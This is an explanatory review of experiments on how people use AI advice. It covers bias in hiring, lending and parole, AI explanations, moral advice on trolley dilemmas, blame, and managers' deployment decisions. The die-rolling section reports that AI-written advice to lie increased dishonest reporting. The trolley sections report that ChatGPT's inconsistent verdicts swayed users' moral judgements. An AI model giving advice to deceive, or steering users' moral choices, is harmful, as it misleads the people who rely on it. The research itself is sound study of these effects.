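In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants whose explanations showed gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw relevant words. But they were no better at identifying wrong recommendations. Accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with relevant words and 58% with gendered words, and these differences weren't significant.

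Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. Their overrides were just as indiscriminate. Participants rated the AI after the task, so some may have called it unfair because they had disagreed with it so often.

### A smaller gap without better judgement

Schoeffer and colleagues measured fairness by comparing error rates for men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Explanations based on gendered words cut the gap to about 10 points, while those based on relevant words widened it.

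People can become fairer without becoming more accurate. Suppose the AI labels six women as teachers, but three of them are professors. A participant grows suspicious and rejects one in three of these labels at random. On average, she corrects one error and makes a new one. Her accuracy stays the same, but she recognises more of the women professors, so the gap between them and the men professors gets smaller.

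Part of the narrowing in the experiment also seems to have come from participants mistaking more male professors for teachers. An employer who wants errors to affect men and women equally would count the result as progress, but one who wants fewer qualified people overlooked would not.

Overriding an AI whenever its explanation mentions gender could be harmful if the AI's use of gender happened to offset a bias somewhere else. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that leaving out a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair results. Whether this simple rule leads to fairer decisions depends on the direction of the AI's errors.

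### Noticing bias and following it anyway

The explanations that helped participants notice gender bias in the lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues also made their decisions less fair.

The 350 online participants each began with ten loan applicants, five men and five women. The AI predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. Participants who saw a bar chart explaining the predictions approved fewer women than those who saw only the predictions. This happened whether the chart had a bar for gender or for its proxy, the applicant's university.

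Participants were also more accurate with the charts, but this is misleading. The researchers had skewed the repayment data against women, so participants who copied the AI's bias would tend to score better. A lender that judged staff by accuracy on similar records would reward them for discriminating.

Participants' written comments suggest how the charts influenced them. Some who saw the university bar wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good university. Without the chart, people relied on their own opinions of the universities, which didn't necessarily match the AI's. Others noticed the gender bar and tried to ignore it, but found enough other negative bars to agree with the AI anyway. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

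Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise unfair predictions they should challenge. They cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led to more unfair decisions even after participants lost access to the AI. If this happened in hiring, a manager who had worked with the grader for a year might keep marking down applicants with employment gaps after the company stopped using it.

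### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the AI had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below US regulators' 80% threshold. Some of the participants who had seen the applicants' universities also learned which colleges had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

Participants with charts now approved more women. The ratio of women's to men's approvals rose significantly in the university version, but too little to be significant in the gender version, partly because approvals of men also went up slightly. Among participants without charts, the information did not significantly change the balance between men and women, although people who learned about the colleges rated the AI as less fair.

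These results don't show that a company should provide both a chart and a disclosure of bias. When the researchers compared people who had both with people who had neither, they found no significant difference in how fairly the two groups treated women. The disclosure seems to have mostly undone the harm that the charts had caused. It also always came second, after a survey that asked about fairness, so the survey may have prompted some of the improvement.

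A company that already shows charts should still disclose what it knows about bias. Some participants couldn't remember which colleges were women's colleges by the time they needed to know. In the hiring case, a note that most long employment gaps are due to parental leave would therefore be more useful next to the row on gaps than in a training course.

These results seem at odds with Chan's loan experiment, in which more people treated borrowers equally after an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a risk score. The way the choices were presented may explain some of the difference. Chan's participants saw two borrowers together and could approve both, so they had an obvious way to treat them equally. Participants in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues judged applicants one at a time, and would have had to keep track of how they were treating men and women across ten decisions.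 The type of explanation also differed. When Schoeffer and colleagues highlighted gendered words, people had no respectable reason to agree with the AI, whereas a chart with about six bars gives them several. None of these experiments deliberately varied these features, so this is only a guess.

### A display designed to reveal bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried a display that showed the AI's bias directly, whereas readers of the explanations described above had to find any bias themselves. A dashed red line marked how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group, and bars showed how much each input contributed to the bias.

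The researchers recruited 48 Americans without relevant expertise: 12 Black men, 12 Black women, 12 white men and 12 white women. The participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose criminal records came from the COMPAS data that ProPublica had analysed. Race and criminal history are linked in the original data, so the researchers removed this link by giving the same criminal record to a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, with different names, ages and photographs. Any consistent difference in how participants treated these groups would therefore come from the participants themselves.

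Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the bias display. The AI was simulated and was right exactly half the time. The bias figures were randomly generated, so they couldn't help participants tell which recommendations were wrong.

For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between accuracy on Black candidates and accuracy on white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The gap averaged 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the display. The researchers conclude that the display made decisions fairer.

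One reason for doubt is that the gap between men and women shrank by about as much, from 24.5 points to 17.2 and then 11.0, although the display contained no information about bias against either sex. A more serious problem is the number of cases participants judged, which was 8 alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the display.

### How large a gap chance would produce

With eight cases, each participant judged four Black and four white candidates, so one extra mistake in one group would create a 25-point gap in accuracy between the groups, even if the mistake was bad luck. With 32 cases, there are 16 candidates in each group, and one extra mistake creates a gap of only about 6 points. Gaps will therefore tend to shrink as people judge more cases, whether or not their decisions become fairer.

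The following calculation of this effect is this reference's own and doesn't come from the study. Suppose a participant has no racial bias and a 60% chance of judging any candidate correctly, which is close to the accuracy in all three conditions. If there are n candidates in each racial group, the difference between her two accuracy rates has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n). For a difference that varies around zero in a bell curve, the average size, ignoring plus and minus signs, is about 0.80 times the standard deviation. So:

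average gap ≈ 0.80 × √(0.48 / n)

This comes to about 28, 20 and 14 points for groups of 4, 8 and 16 candidates. The bell curve is only an approximation with so few cases. The slightly lower figures in the table come from working through every possible combination of right and wrong answers.

| Condition | Candidates per racial group | Average gap from chance alone | Reported race gap | Reported sex gap |
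|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| Recommendation | 8 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Recommendation and bias display | 16 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

Chance alone would produce nearly the whole pattern. The last two rows are the most important comparison for judging the display, since both include a recommendation. The race gap fell by 5.6 points between them, compared with 5.5 expected by chance.

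The variation between participants is also consistent with chance. For people working alone, chance would give individual race gaps a standard deviation of 22.1 points, the same as the reported figure. None of the reported gaps is larger than chance would produce, so these figures don't show that the participants were biased to begin with.

Some of the gaps are smaller than the calculation predicts, as expected, because real cases vary in difficulty. If everyone gets the easy cases right and the hard ones wrong, and both racial groups contain a similar mix of the two, chance tends to produce smaller gaps between the groups.

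Statistical significance doesn't rule out this explanation. Among 48 unbiased participants, the expected fall from 26.7 to 13.7 points would be about 3.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the average). Most repetitions of the experiment would therefore find a significant apparent improvement even if the display did nothing.

### The researchers' reply

Daish and colleagues anticipated an objection to the unequal numbers, so before the experiment they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many sets of artificial answers. They found that the variability introduced by their design was not significant. They give no figures from the simulation, so their finding is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. The simulation may, for example, have tested average accuracy, which, unlike the average gap, doesn't depend on how many cases people judge.

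They also had good reason to ignore the direction of each gap. Otherwise, if one participant were harsher on Black candidates and another equally harsh on white candidates, their gaps would cancel out and both would look fair. But ignoring the direction also prevents lucky and unlucky guesses from cancelling out.

The other fairness measures have the same weakness, some to a greater degree. One compares how often participants refused parole to Black and white candidates who didn't reoffend. In the condition without AI, each participant saw only two such candidates of each race, so a single decision could change a participant's refusal rate for one race by 50 percentage points.

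Another result seems to favour the display, but it depends partly on how refusals were averaged. Of the people each participant refused parole, the share who had reoffended averaged 45% without AI, 53% with recommendations and 63% with the display. Exactly half the candidates in each condition had reoffended, and participants working alone were right 60% of the time, so as a group they must have refused more reoffenders than non-reoffenders. The share across all their refusals must therefore be above 50%. The average is only 45% because it gives participants who refused one person the same weight as those who refused five. Such small numbers of refusals are more likely when people judge only eight cases.

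The display may still be useful. Participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so many of them understood something of what they saw. But they found the system harder to use with the display, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for the recommendations alone. The display didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.

The researchers could check their main result without running the experiment again. For each participant, they could repeatedly draw a balanced set of eight cases at random from each condition and calculate the gaps each time. If the gap is still smaller with the display, unequal numbers of cases can't be the reason.

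Employers could easily make the same mistake with their own records. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the decisions people make with an AI, as well as testing the AI. Suppose the logistics company calculates each manager's gap between men and women for the month before it introduces explanations and for the four months after. The average gap will probably shrink even if the managers ignore every explanation. The company should compare equal numbers of decisions and record whether men or women do worse.

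## Whether reasons and disclosure change moral judgement

Researchers who study hiring, lending and parole can check decisions against records of who performed well, repaid or reoffended, but some of the manager's questions can't be checked this way. She might ask a chatbot whether Applicant B should get the job because B would otherwise lose her visa, or whether it is all right to tell B that A simply interviewed better. People disagree about the first question, and the second is a request for permission to lie. Experiments on these two kinds of advice use a famous moral dilemma and a private die roll as simple stand-ins.

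### Contradictory advice about a runaway trolley

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT, in a new conversation each time, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one before asking them to judge one of two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the stranger.

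This design works even though the dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, because nobody's judgement should depend on which of two contradictory answers a chatbot happened to produce. Participants' judgements did depend on this in both dilemmas. A later paper by the same researchers, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives percentages for the bridge dilemma. Among participants who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour and 25% after advice against.

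Other participants read the same texts but thought they came from "a moral advisor". In the switch dilemma, this made no detectable difference to the advice's influence (p = 0.62). In the bridge dilemma, 72% approved of pushing when the moral advisor recommended it. Knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT may have weakened its influence slightly (p = 0.054), but the advice still reversed the majority view.

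The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 Americans who took part, because the researchers had planned to exclude anyone who couldn't correctly identify both the advisor and the advice. People who didn't take in the advice could hardly be influenced by it, so the effect across all participants was probably smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the advice to push had more influence than the advice not to.

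Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. That figure may be about right rather than a sign of self-deception. Whatever the approval rate for pushing would have been without advice, the two groups' shifts away from it add up to 38 points. Averaged over two equal groups, this means at least 19% of participants must have given an answer they wouldn't have given alone, which is close to the 20% who admitted it.

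There is better evidence that people misjudged how much the advice influenced them. Krügel and colleagues worked out which judgements participants claimed they would have made alone, and found that these still depended on the advice they had read. Some of the people swayed by the advice evidently didn't know it. Participants more readily believed that the advice had swayed others, and estimated that only 67% of them would have made the same judgement without it.

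Ikeda followed up this work in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024), which reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, though some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions.

If a chatbot's advice were consistent instead of contradictory, it would push all users in the same direction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on these two dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more favourable to sacrificing one person to save five. If a chatbot learns a moral leaning from what people write and then gives them advice that reflects it, the leaning could become self-reinforcing.

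### The same advice without the argument

ChatGPT's answers in the first experiment included arguments, which the researchers describe as well phrased but not particularly deep. In the later experiment, they tested whether the arguments mattered by giving 1,269 Americans advice on the bridge dilemma, either with an argument or without one. They attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor.

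When ChatGPT's advice came with an argument, 70% of participants approved of pushing after advice in favour and 27% after advice against, much as before. Removing the argument hardly changed the results. Approval didn't differ significantly between the four combinations of source and argument, whether the advice was to push (p = 0.36) or not to (p = 0.19). If the groups were of similar size, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of about seven points between advice with and without an argument, but advice without one clearly produced most of the effect.

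By contrast, in several experiments on factual questions, people followed an AI more often when it gave written rationales. The results may differ because arguments about the bridge contain no new information. Anyone told to push the stranger can work out that five lives are more than one. A reason might have more effect on the manager's moral judgement if it gave her information she didn't have, such as how the grader had treated a maternity leave.

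Reasons may also matter more when they match what the reader cares about. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) inferred what 167 participants cared about in three decision tasks and varied how closely the AI's explanations matched it. A closer match made people agree with the AI more in an objective task and a subjective one. In a high-stakes task, it mainly improved their opinion of the explanations and didn't improve their decisions. Participants broadly expected to be told about such tailoring. The trolley arguments were not tailored to anyone, so they can't show how a chatbot could influence a manager whose values it had learned.

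Krügel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should decline to take a moral stance and ideally set out arguments on both sides. Their later result makes this more appealing, because it suggests that the verdict is the part that influences people. However, they didn't test a chatbot that gives arguments without a verdict.

### Advice to lie for money

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues had 1,817 online participants roll a die in private and report the result. A reported one was worth £0.50 and a reported six £3, though only a randomly chosen tenth of participants received this money. Most participants read some advice before reporting. Other participants had written some of the advice, and GPT-J, a fairly small language model that the researchers had trained on those texts, wrote the rest.

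The researchers' example of the danger is software that analyses recorded sales calls and tells employees how to sell more. If deceiving customers increases sales, the software may detect that pattern and recommend deception, even though nobody intended it to.

The table shows the results for people who weren't told whether their advice came from a person or an AI.

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
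|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 21% |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.01 | 22% |
| Human advice to be honest | 3.93 | 19% |
| AI advice to lie | 4.60 | 32% |
| Human advice to lie | 4.59 | 39% |

If everyone had been honest, the average reported roll would have been 3.5 and 17% of people would have reported a six. Some participants therefore lied without any encouragement. Advice to lie increased lying, and advice to be honest didn't reduce it.

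Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie made no detectable difference either. Their average report was 4.62 when they knew and 4.60 when they didn't. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −0.25 to +0.29, so disclosure could still have removed up to about 40% of the advice's effect.

This is a fairly direct test of the OECD's awareness clause, under which people should know when they are dealing with AI, and a less direct test of the clause on general understanding. The notice explained that the algorithm had learned from a huge collection of text and worked by predicting the next word, but the other group read this too. People in that group also knew there was a 50% chance their advice came from an AI, and only lacked confirmation. When asked to guess, they were right 49.9% of the time, so they could not tell without a notice.

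The OECD has other reasons for disclosure. A person who knows that a chatbot wrote the advice can complain to its provider or look for a second opinion. But if the logistics company's software suggests telling B that A interviewed better, an "AI-generated" label probably won't stop the manager from sending the letter.

### Excuse, anchor or relief

Advice could work as an excuse, by giving people permission to do what they already wanted to do. If so, it should work in only one direction. In the die-rolling experiment, advice raised reports but did not lower them, even though reports without advice were half a point above the honest average and so had room to fall. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023), in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, similarly conclude from their own experiments that users take advantage of a bot's failures instead of correcting them.

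An anchor is a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it even if it carries no information. Advice that acts as an anchor should move people towards honesty as well as away from it, so anchoring explains the die-roll results poorly. It explains the trolley results better, since nobody stood to gain from pushing an imaginary stranger. But Ikeda found that advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

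The trolley researchers favour a third account, in which advice relieves people of a painful choice and they find reasons for it afterwards. One of Ikeda's results supports this. People who worried more about making wrong decisions were more easily influenced by both ChatGPT and an expert, and their susceptibility was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

The excuse account also needs some refinement, because participants in the die-rolling experiment held themselves mostly responsible. On a scale from 0 (I am fully responsible) to 100 (the advisor is fully responsible), their average answer was 28, and it was about the same for human and AI advisors. Assigning more responsibility to the advisor was not associated with reporting higher rolls, but considering lying more justifiable or more common was. Both beliefs were stronger after advice to lie, so the advice seems to have made lying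 look normal and defensible. Leib and colleagues asked these questions after the die roll, though, so some people may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had just done.

Any of these accounts would explain why adding an argument changes little. An anchor works without reasons, someone who wants relief needs only a verdict, and someone who wants the money already has a motive.

Small changes to the experiments could distinguish between the accounts. If researchers told participants that a coin toss had determined the advice, and the advice still influenced their judgements, that would point to anchoring. Paying people to approve or disapprove of the sacrifice would show whether they follow advice mainly when it suits them. Adding the option "I can't decide" would test the relief account, because people could then escape the dilemma without following anyone's advice.

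The accounts also imply different remedies. Having to justify the decision might restrain a manager who uses advice as an excuse, but a manager who anchors on the advice would benefit more from making up her mind before she asks for it.

### Who gets the blame when an AI explains itself

Explanations could also affect moral decisions by changing who expects to be held responsible for them. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations produced after a decision may obscure human responsibility. People blame someone partly for acting on bad reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons may seem blameworthy, which makes the company that built it look less responsible.

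They also worry that explanations will shift responsibility to the affected person. Applicant B learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have scored 76 without the long gap in her employment. People can easily hear this as a statement about what she should have done, although she had no control over how the grader treated maternity leave.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested part of the argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines*. In the first of three studies, 209 Americans read about Taylor, whose application for a software job an AI had rejected. The AI gave no explanation, said Taylor lacked the necessary experience, or said it had rejected Taylor for being a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the hiring company deserved.

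The explanation about experience didn't significantly change the blame for any of them. This counts against both the fear that explanations turn the AI into a scapegoat and the hope that they help people hold somebody responsible. With about 70 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger effects.

The sexist explanation made people blame the developer and the company more, but not the AI. In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital's AI that failed to prioritise a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. How much they blamed the developer depended most on whether the explanation was discriminatory, while how much they blamed the hospital depended most on whether the patient died.

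These results give companies an awkward incentive to offer bland explanations, because an honest explanation that reveals discrimination brings more blame, while a bland one about experience does not. "Her recent record offers less continuity" sounds much more like the explanation about experience, even if the underlying cause is closer to sexism.

In both studies the AI made the decision and the "user" was an organisation, so they can't show how much people would blame an individual manager who had followed a recommendation. Lima and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

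### Whether people with an AI colleague feel less responsible

In Matschak and colleagues' car-price experiment, people who found the AI more transparent also held it more responsible for the outcome. Experiments on harmful mistakes suggest that working with an AI can have the opposite effect.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 online participants. Participants read about a bank team made up of either two employees or an employee and an AI. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against borrowers or lending people more than they could repay, and it was unclear which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. The employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI, whether participants imagined being the employee or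 judged somebody else.

In the first study, people who imagined working with an AI gave themselves more responsibility than those with a human colleague did, but still slightly less than half (47.8, compared with 40.8). The researchers attribute the difference partly to participants seeing the AI as having less freedom to act. But because the scale divides responsibility between two parties, a higher score could mean either that people felt guiltier or that they thought a machine was a poor target for blame.

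None of the four studies varied the AI's explanations, and the effect of explanations is hard to predict. People might blame the employee more if the AI gave a table of weights, which could make it look like a fixed formula, and less if it gave a fluent paragraph of reasons, which could make it look more like a colleague who had thought about the case. Researchers could test this by adding each kind of explanation to the bank scenario.

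Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński found that managers felt more responsible for ethically questionable marketing decisions when AI was involved, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*. This is encouraging, but feeling responsible may not change what people do. The participants who lied about their die rolls also took most of the responsibility.

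### From online panels to managers

Almost everyone in these experiments came from an online panel. The trolley participants in the 2023 study earned $1.25 for about five minutes' work and never had to defend their answers. A manager deciding whether to lie to B has a reputation to protect, a company policy to follow and perhaps a lawyer to consult. These could make her more careful with advice, or more eager for advice she can cite in her defence.

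The die-rolling task is more likely than the trolley dilemmas to reflect behaviour at work. Leib and colleagues cite research in which people who lied in such tasks were also more likely to travel on public transport without paying and to miss work without a reason. Managers, too, probably follow advice when they profit from it, although a bonus or a promotion is worth far more than £3 and they can be punished if caught. It is much more doubtful that pushing a stranger off a bridge resembles any decision a manager makes.

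The closest evidence on disclosure from practitioners agrees with the online experiments. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the warning about discrimination didn't seem to make the professionals any more cautious.

The same Polish university's *Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm?* describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers, working with an AI or with other people, had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about candidates to make recruitment more effective. The same dilemma could be used to test whether the trolley result holds for managers, by giving half of a similar group an AI recommendation with reasons and the other half the same recommendation without them.

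## How managers decide whether to deploy a risky AI system

Before the hiring manager saw a grade for Applicant B, someone at the vendor approved the grader for sale and someone at the logistics company agreed to use it. Either of them could have protected B, and other women returning from maternity leave, by refusing. The warning in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment seemed to have little effect on people already using a biased AI, so these earlier decisions may matter more.

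A manager who approves a system needs to know how it behaves overall, since there is no individual output to explain. The OECD's clause on capabilities and limitations covers this information.

### A risk score of 25% and a limit of 20%

Domin and Klawitter tested a very short form of this information, an AI risk score. They recruited 1,100 people with business management experience through the online platform Prolific and paid them $2 each. Participants imagined working for a company that builds AI systems, and decided whether a client could use one. The company had already put considerable time and money into the system and expected it to benefit the client significantly. The two groups read different accounts of the risk:

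| | Group without a score | Group with a score |
|---|---|---|
| What the technology team reported | "too much ethical risk" | "an AI risk score of 25%" |
| What the company prohibited | Systems with too much ethical risk | Systems with a score above 20% |

In both versions, approving the system breaks the company's rule, and Domin and Klawitter count approval as the unethical decision. Participants rated how likely they were to approve it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The average rating was 4.65 without the score and 3.87 with it. Both averages are below the midpoint of 5.5, so the average participant leaned against deployment even without the score.

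The difference of 0.78 points is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The standardised effect is fairly small, at 0.29 (the difference divided by the answers' standard deviation of about 2.67). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one without the score would be more willing to deploy the system about 58% of the time.

### Why the number might have helped

Domin and Klawitter think the score made the situation less ambiguous, which is plausible. "Too much ethical risk" sounds like an opinion, so a manager under pressure to recover an investment can tell herself that the technology team is being cautious. She can't dismiss a score of 25 in the same way when the limit is 20. The score made people stricter even though it showed that the system was only five points over the limit.

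But the experiment changed several things at once. The second group received a measurement, a numerical limit and a sentence on what the score represented. Participants may have responded to the precise limit, to the authority of a number, or to the thought that anyone could later prove they had broken the rule. Telling a third group only that the system was "above the company's limit" would help separate these possibilities.

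Participants also chose a main reason for their decision from a list of six. Of the 137 people who saw neither a score in the first scenario nor a specific use for the system in the second, 47% said the risk was close enough to the company's threshold, compared with 25% of the other 818. Domin and Klawitter take this as further evidence that the score reduced ambiguity.

This evidence is weak because the larger group includes people who saw no score in the first scenario, and everyone had seen a score in the second scenario before giving a reason. The list also had no option saying that the company prohibited the system, so people who refused for that reason had no good answer to choose. More people in the larger group distrusted the risk assessment (13% compared with 4%), perhaps because a specific number is easier for sceptics to question.

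The score wasn't an explanation, because it left out what the system might do wrong, whom it might harm and why it had received 25%. The experiment shows that a precise warning can make people slightly less likely than a vague one does to say they would break a company rule. Their choices were hypothetical, so nobody could lose a client by refusing or harm anyone by approving.

### Whether the excluded participants matter

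Domin and Klawitter removed 145 participants who failed a check on whether they had noticed the relevant information, leaving 955. In the main comparison, participants with a score had to confirm that they knew about it, but those without one had no equivalent check. If careless participants are more willing to deploy risky systems, removing them only from the score group would make the score look more effective than it was.

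The group sizes suggest that this hardly happened. In the second scenario, participants saw one of three uses for the system or no use, and an equal split would have put 275 people in each group. The group with no stated use still had 277 people at the end, even though about half of them had faced the score check. The other three groups, who also had to confirm that they had noticed the use, ended with 238, 218 and 221. Nearly all the exclusions therefore seem to come from the checks on use, which applied whether or not people had seen a score at first.

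The effect would remain even in a worse case. If the score group had about 480 people, roughly 70 excluded people would all have had to answer 10 to raise its average to 4.65. The paper's table gives the two main group sizes as 360 and 594, but these are probably a copying error because they exactly match the numbers of women and men in the sample. The reported test result also fits groups of more equal size.

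### What the question about transparency tested

In the second scenario, all participants considered a new system with a score of 25%, again above the 20% limit. The system was described as screening university applicants, job applicants or people claiming government benefits, or its use wasn't mentioned. For each of the five OECD principles, participants then rated how likely they were to deploy the system if one of the ethical concerns was about that principle.

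When the concern was transparency and explainability, whether the system was used for admissions, hiring or benefits made no significant difference to managers' decisions (F = 1.47, p = 0.22). This result doesn't show whether transparency itself affects those decisions, because nobody in this part received an explanation, and Domin and Klawitter didn't compare people who had more information about the system with people who had less. With groups of this size, the experiment could also have missed a difference of about half a point between the uses.

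The answers contain something more interesting, which the paper doesn't analyse. The table combines the averages for the four groups.

| Concern | Average likelihood of deploying |
|---|---|
| None specified | 3.65 |
| Transparency and explainability | 3.45 |
| Human accountability | 3.25 |
| People and planet | 2.89 |
| Security and privacy | 2.72 |
| Human rights and fairness | 2.66 |

Participants treated a transparency problem as the least serious of the five. With 954 people, the 0.8-point gap between transparency and fairness is much too large to be chance, though the order of the questions may have influenced it. The wording probably did too, since "human rights" sounds more serious than "explainability". Still, managers who dismiss transparency problems may never learn about fairness problems, because a company that can't explain a hiring tool may be unable to tell whether the tool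 is fair.

### What a single score can hide

A company could report risk scores in the same format for every system, but a score's meaning depends on how it was calculated. Suppose a vendor rates each system's risk from 0% to 100% on each of the five OECD principles and averages the ratings. One grader gets 64% for fairness, because it marks applicants down for maternity leave, and 9% for each of the other four principles. Its average is 20%, so it passes. Another grader gets 25% on all five and fails. A manager who sees only the averages will approve the grader that discriminates against Applicant B.

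Domin and Klawitter recognise part of this problem. They note that goals can conflict. For example, a company that collects less personal data to protect privacy may lack the data to check for bias. They also warn that a score must be accurate because managers may rely on it.

Their experiment couldn't show how dangerous that reliance is, because the score was always above the limit and refusing was always correct. A manager who refused every system would have got a perfect result. If the score had been 15% for a harmful system, people who followed it would have deployed that system. Testing for this kind of over-reliance would require some misleading scores.

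### Biased compared with what

A limit also doesn't account for what happens if the manager decides not to deploy the system. In a hiring department, people would usually make the decisions instead, and they may discriminate more than the AI would.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested how much this comparison matters. In January 2020 they recruited about 1,000 American adults with management experience, half for each of two studies. Each participant read two business cases and said how strongly they recommended adopting the AI in each. In one case, a technology company's hiring software recommended 71% men and 29% women for technical jobs. In the other, a bank's software charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly higher interest.

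A random third of participants also saw figures for the existing human process, which was more unequal in both cases. Another third could click to see these figures, and the rest got no information about the human process.

In the first study, some participants read one of two newspaper-style opinion articles before answering questions about their second case. One article argued that AI can't escape society's biases, and the other accepted that algorithms are biased but argued that they can still be fairer than people. Comparing each person's answers to the two cases helped separate the effect of the article from that person's general attitude to AI.

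| Information | Change in how strongly people recommended the AI |
|---|---|
| Article saying that AI bias is inescapable | −0.28 standard deviations |
| Article comparing AI with human decisions | +0.19 standard deviations |
| Figures for the human process | +0.65 standard deviations |

The +0.19 is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, but the difference between the two articles clearly is. However, the articles came from different publications, *Fortune* and *Harvard Business Review*, as well as making different arguments. The figures for the human process are the better test because they added information to an otherwise identical case. They also had the largest effect of the three, although the comparison group included some people who could have clicked to see them and didn't.

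The article about inescapable bias discouraged people from adopting an AI that would have reduced inequality. Some results suggest its readers were also less interested in examining the human process. They could therefore have felt they were making the ethical choice while leaving a more discriminatory process in place.

This complicates Domin and Klawitter's definition of an ethical decision. They counted refusing a system over the company's bias limit as the right choice, but Cowgill and colleagues' participants could increase discrimination by refusing. A limit on bias is useful, but a manager also needs to know whether the current process would meet it. If neither the system nor the current process does, the company may need to repair the system before using it or change how people make the decision.

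Even the comparison can mislead, because the hiring case didn't give the share of applicants who were women. If 29% were women, the software recommended women and men at the same rate, but if half were, it recommended men about two and a half times as often.

### A physicist's report and a sociologist's

A risk score may be influential partly because it looks scientific. In their second study, Cowgill and colleagues had participants read an expert's report arguing either for or against the AI. Some received a plain version by an expert with a doctorate in sociology. Others received a version by an expert with a doctorate in physics, which made the same argument, repeated it in mathematical notation, and was typeset like a scientific paper.

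When people had to choose between the AI and the existing process, the scientific version made a report against the AI more effective, lowering support by 0.21 standard deviations. When the report favoured the AI, the scientific version raised support by only 0.06, which could easily be chance (p = 0.49). The researchers give this increase as 0.27, but that figure is the difference between the effects on the two kinds of report (−0.21 + 0.27 = 0.06). When people rated how strongly they recommended the AI, the scientific version made no detectable difference to either kind of report.

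There is some evidence that mathematical presentation strengthens a warning, but little that it helps to sell a system. The expert's verdict mattered much more than the presentation. In the plain version, a favourable report raised recommendations by 1.1 standard deviations on the rating scale compared with an unfavourable one. If a company lets a vendor choose the expert, the expert's opinion will probably sway its managers, whether or not the report contains equations.

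### Fear of lawsuits and promises to fix the problem

Cowgill and colleagues also asked how likely the AI was to cause a lawsuit or bad publicity. People who had read that bias is inescapable thought this somewhat more likely, while those who saw figures for the human process thought it less likely. People may therefore be reluctant to use AI partly because they want to protect the company. The researchers point out that human judgements are harder to audit, so abandoning an AI could reduce the risk of a lawsuit without reducing discrimination.

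Information about the law can have a similar effect. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, showed more than a thousand US managers different proposals for regulating AI, assigned at random. The information made managers attach more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, but also made them less willing to adopt AI. They intended to spend more on planning their use of AI and less on things like training employees to use it. Cuéllar and colleagues measured intentions, so the managers may have spent their budgets differently in practice.

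Some employers treat bias in AI hiring tools as a legal risk and adopt the tools anyway. Compare the Cloud's *Employers are treating AI hiring bias as a risk to manage* reports research by Elisabeth Kelan of King's Business School, who calls this "techno-hesitation". A risk score could encourage the same habit, since a manager who has reduced a system's risk from 25% to 20% can consider the matter closed without asking who could still be harmed.

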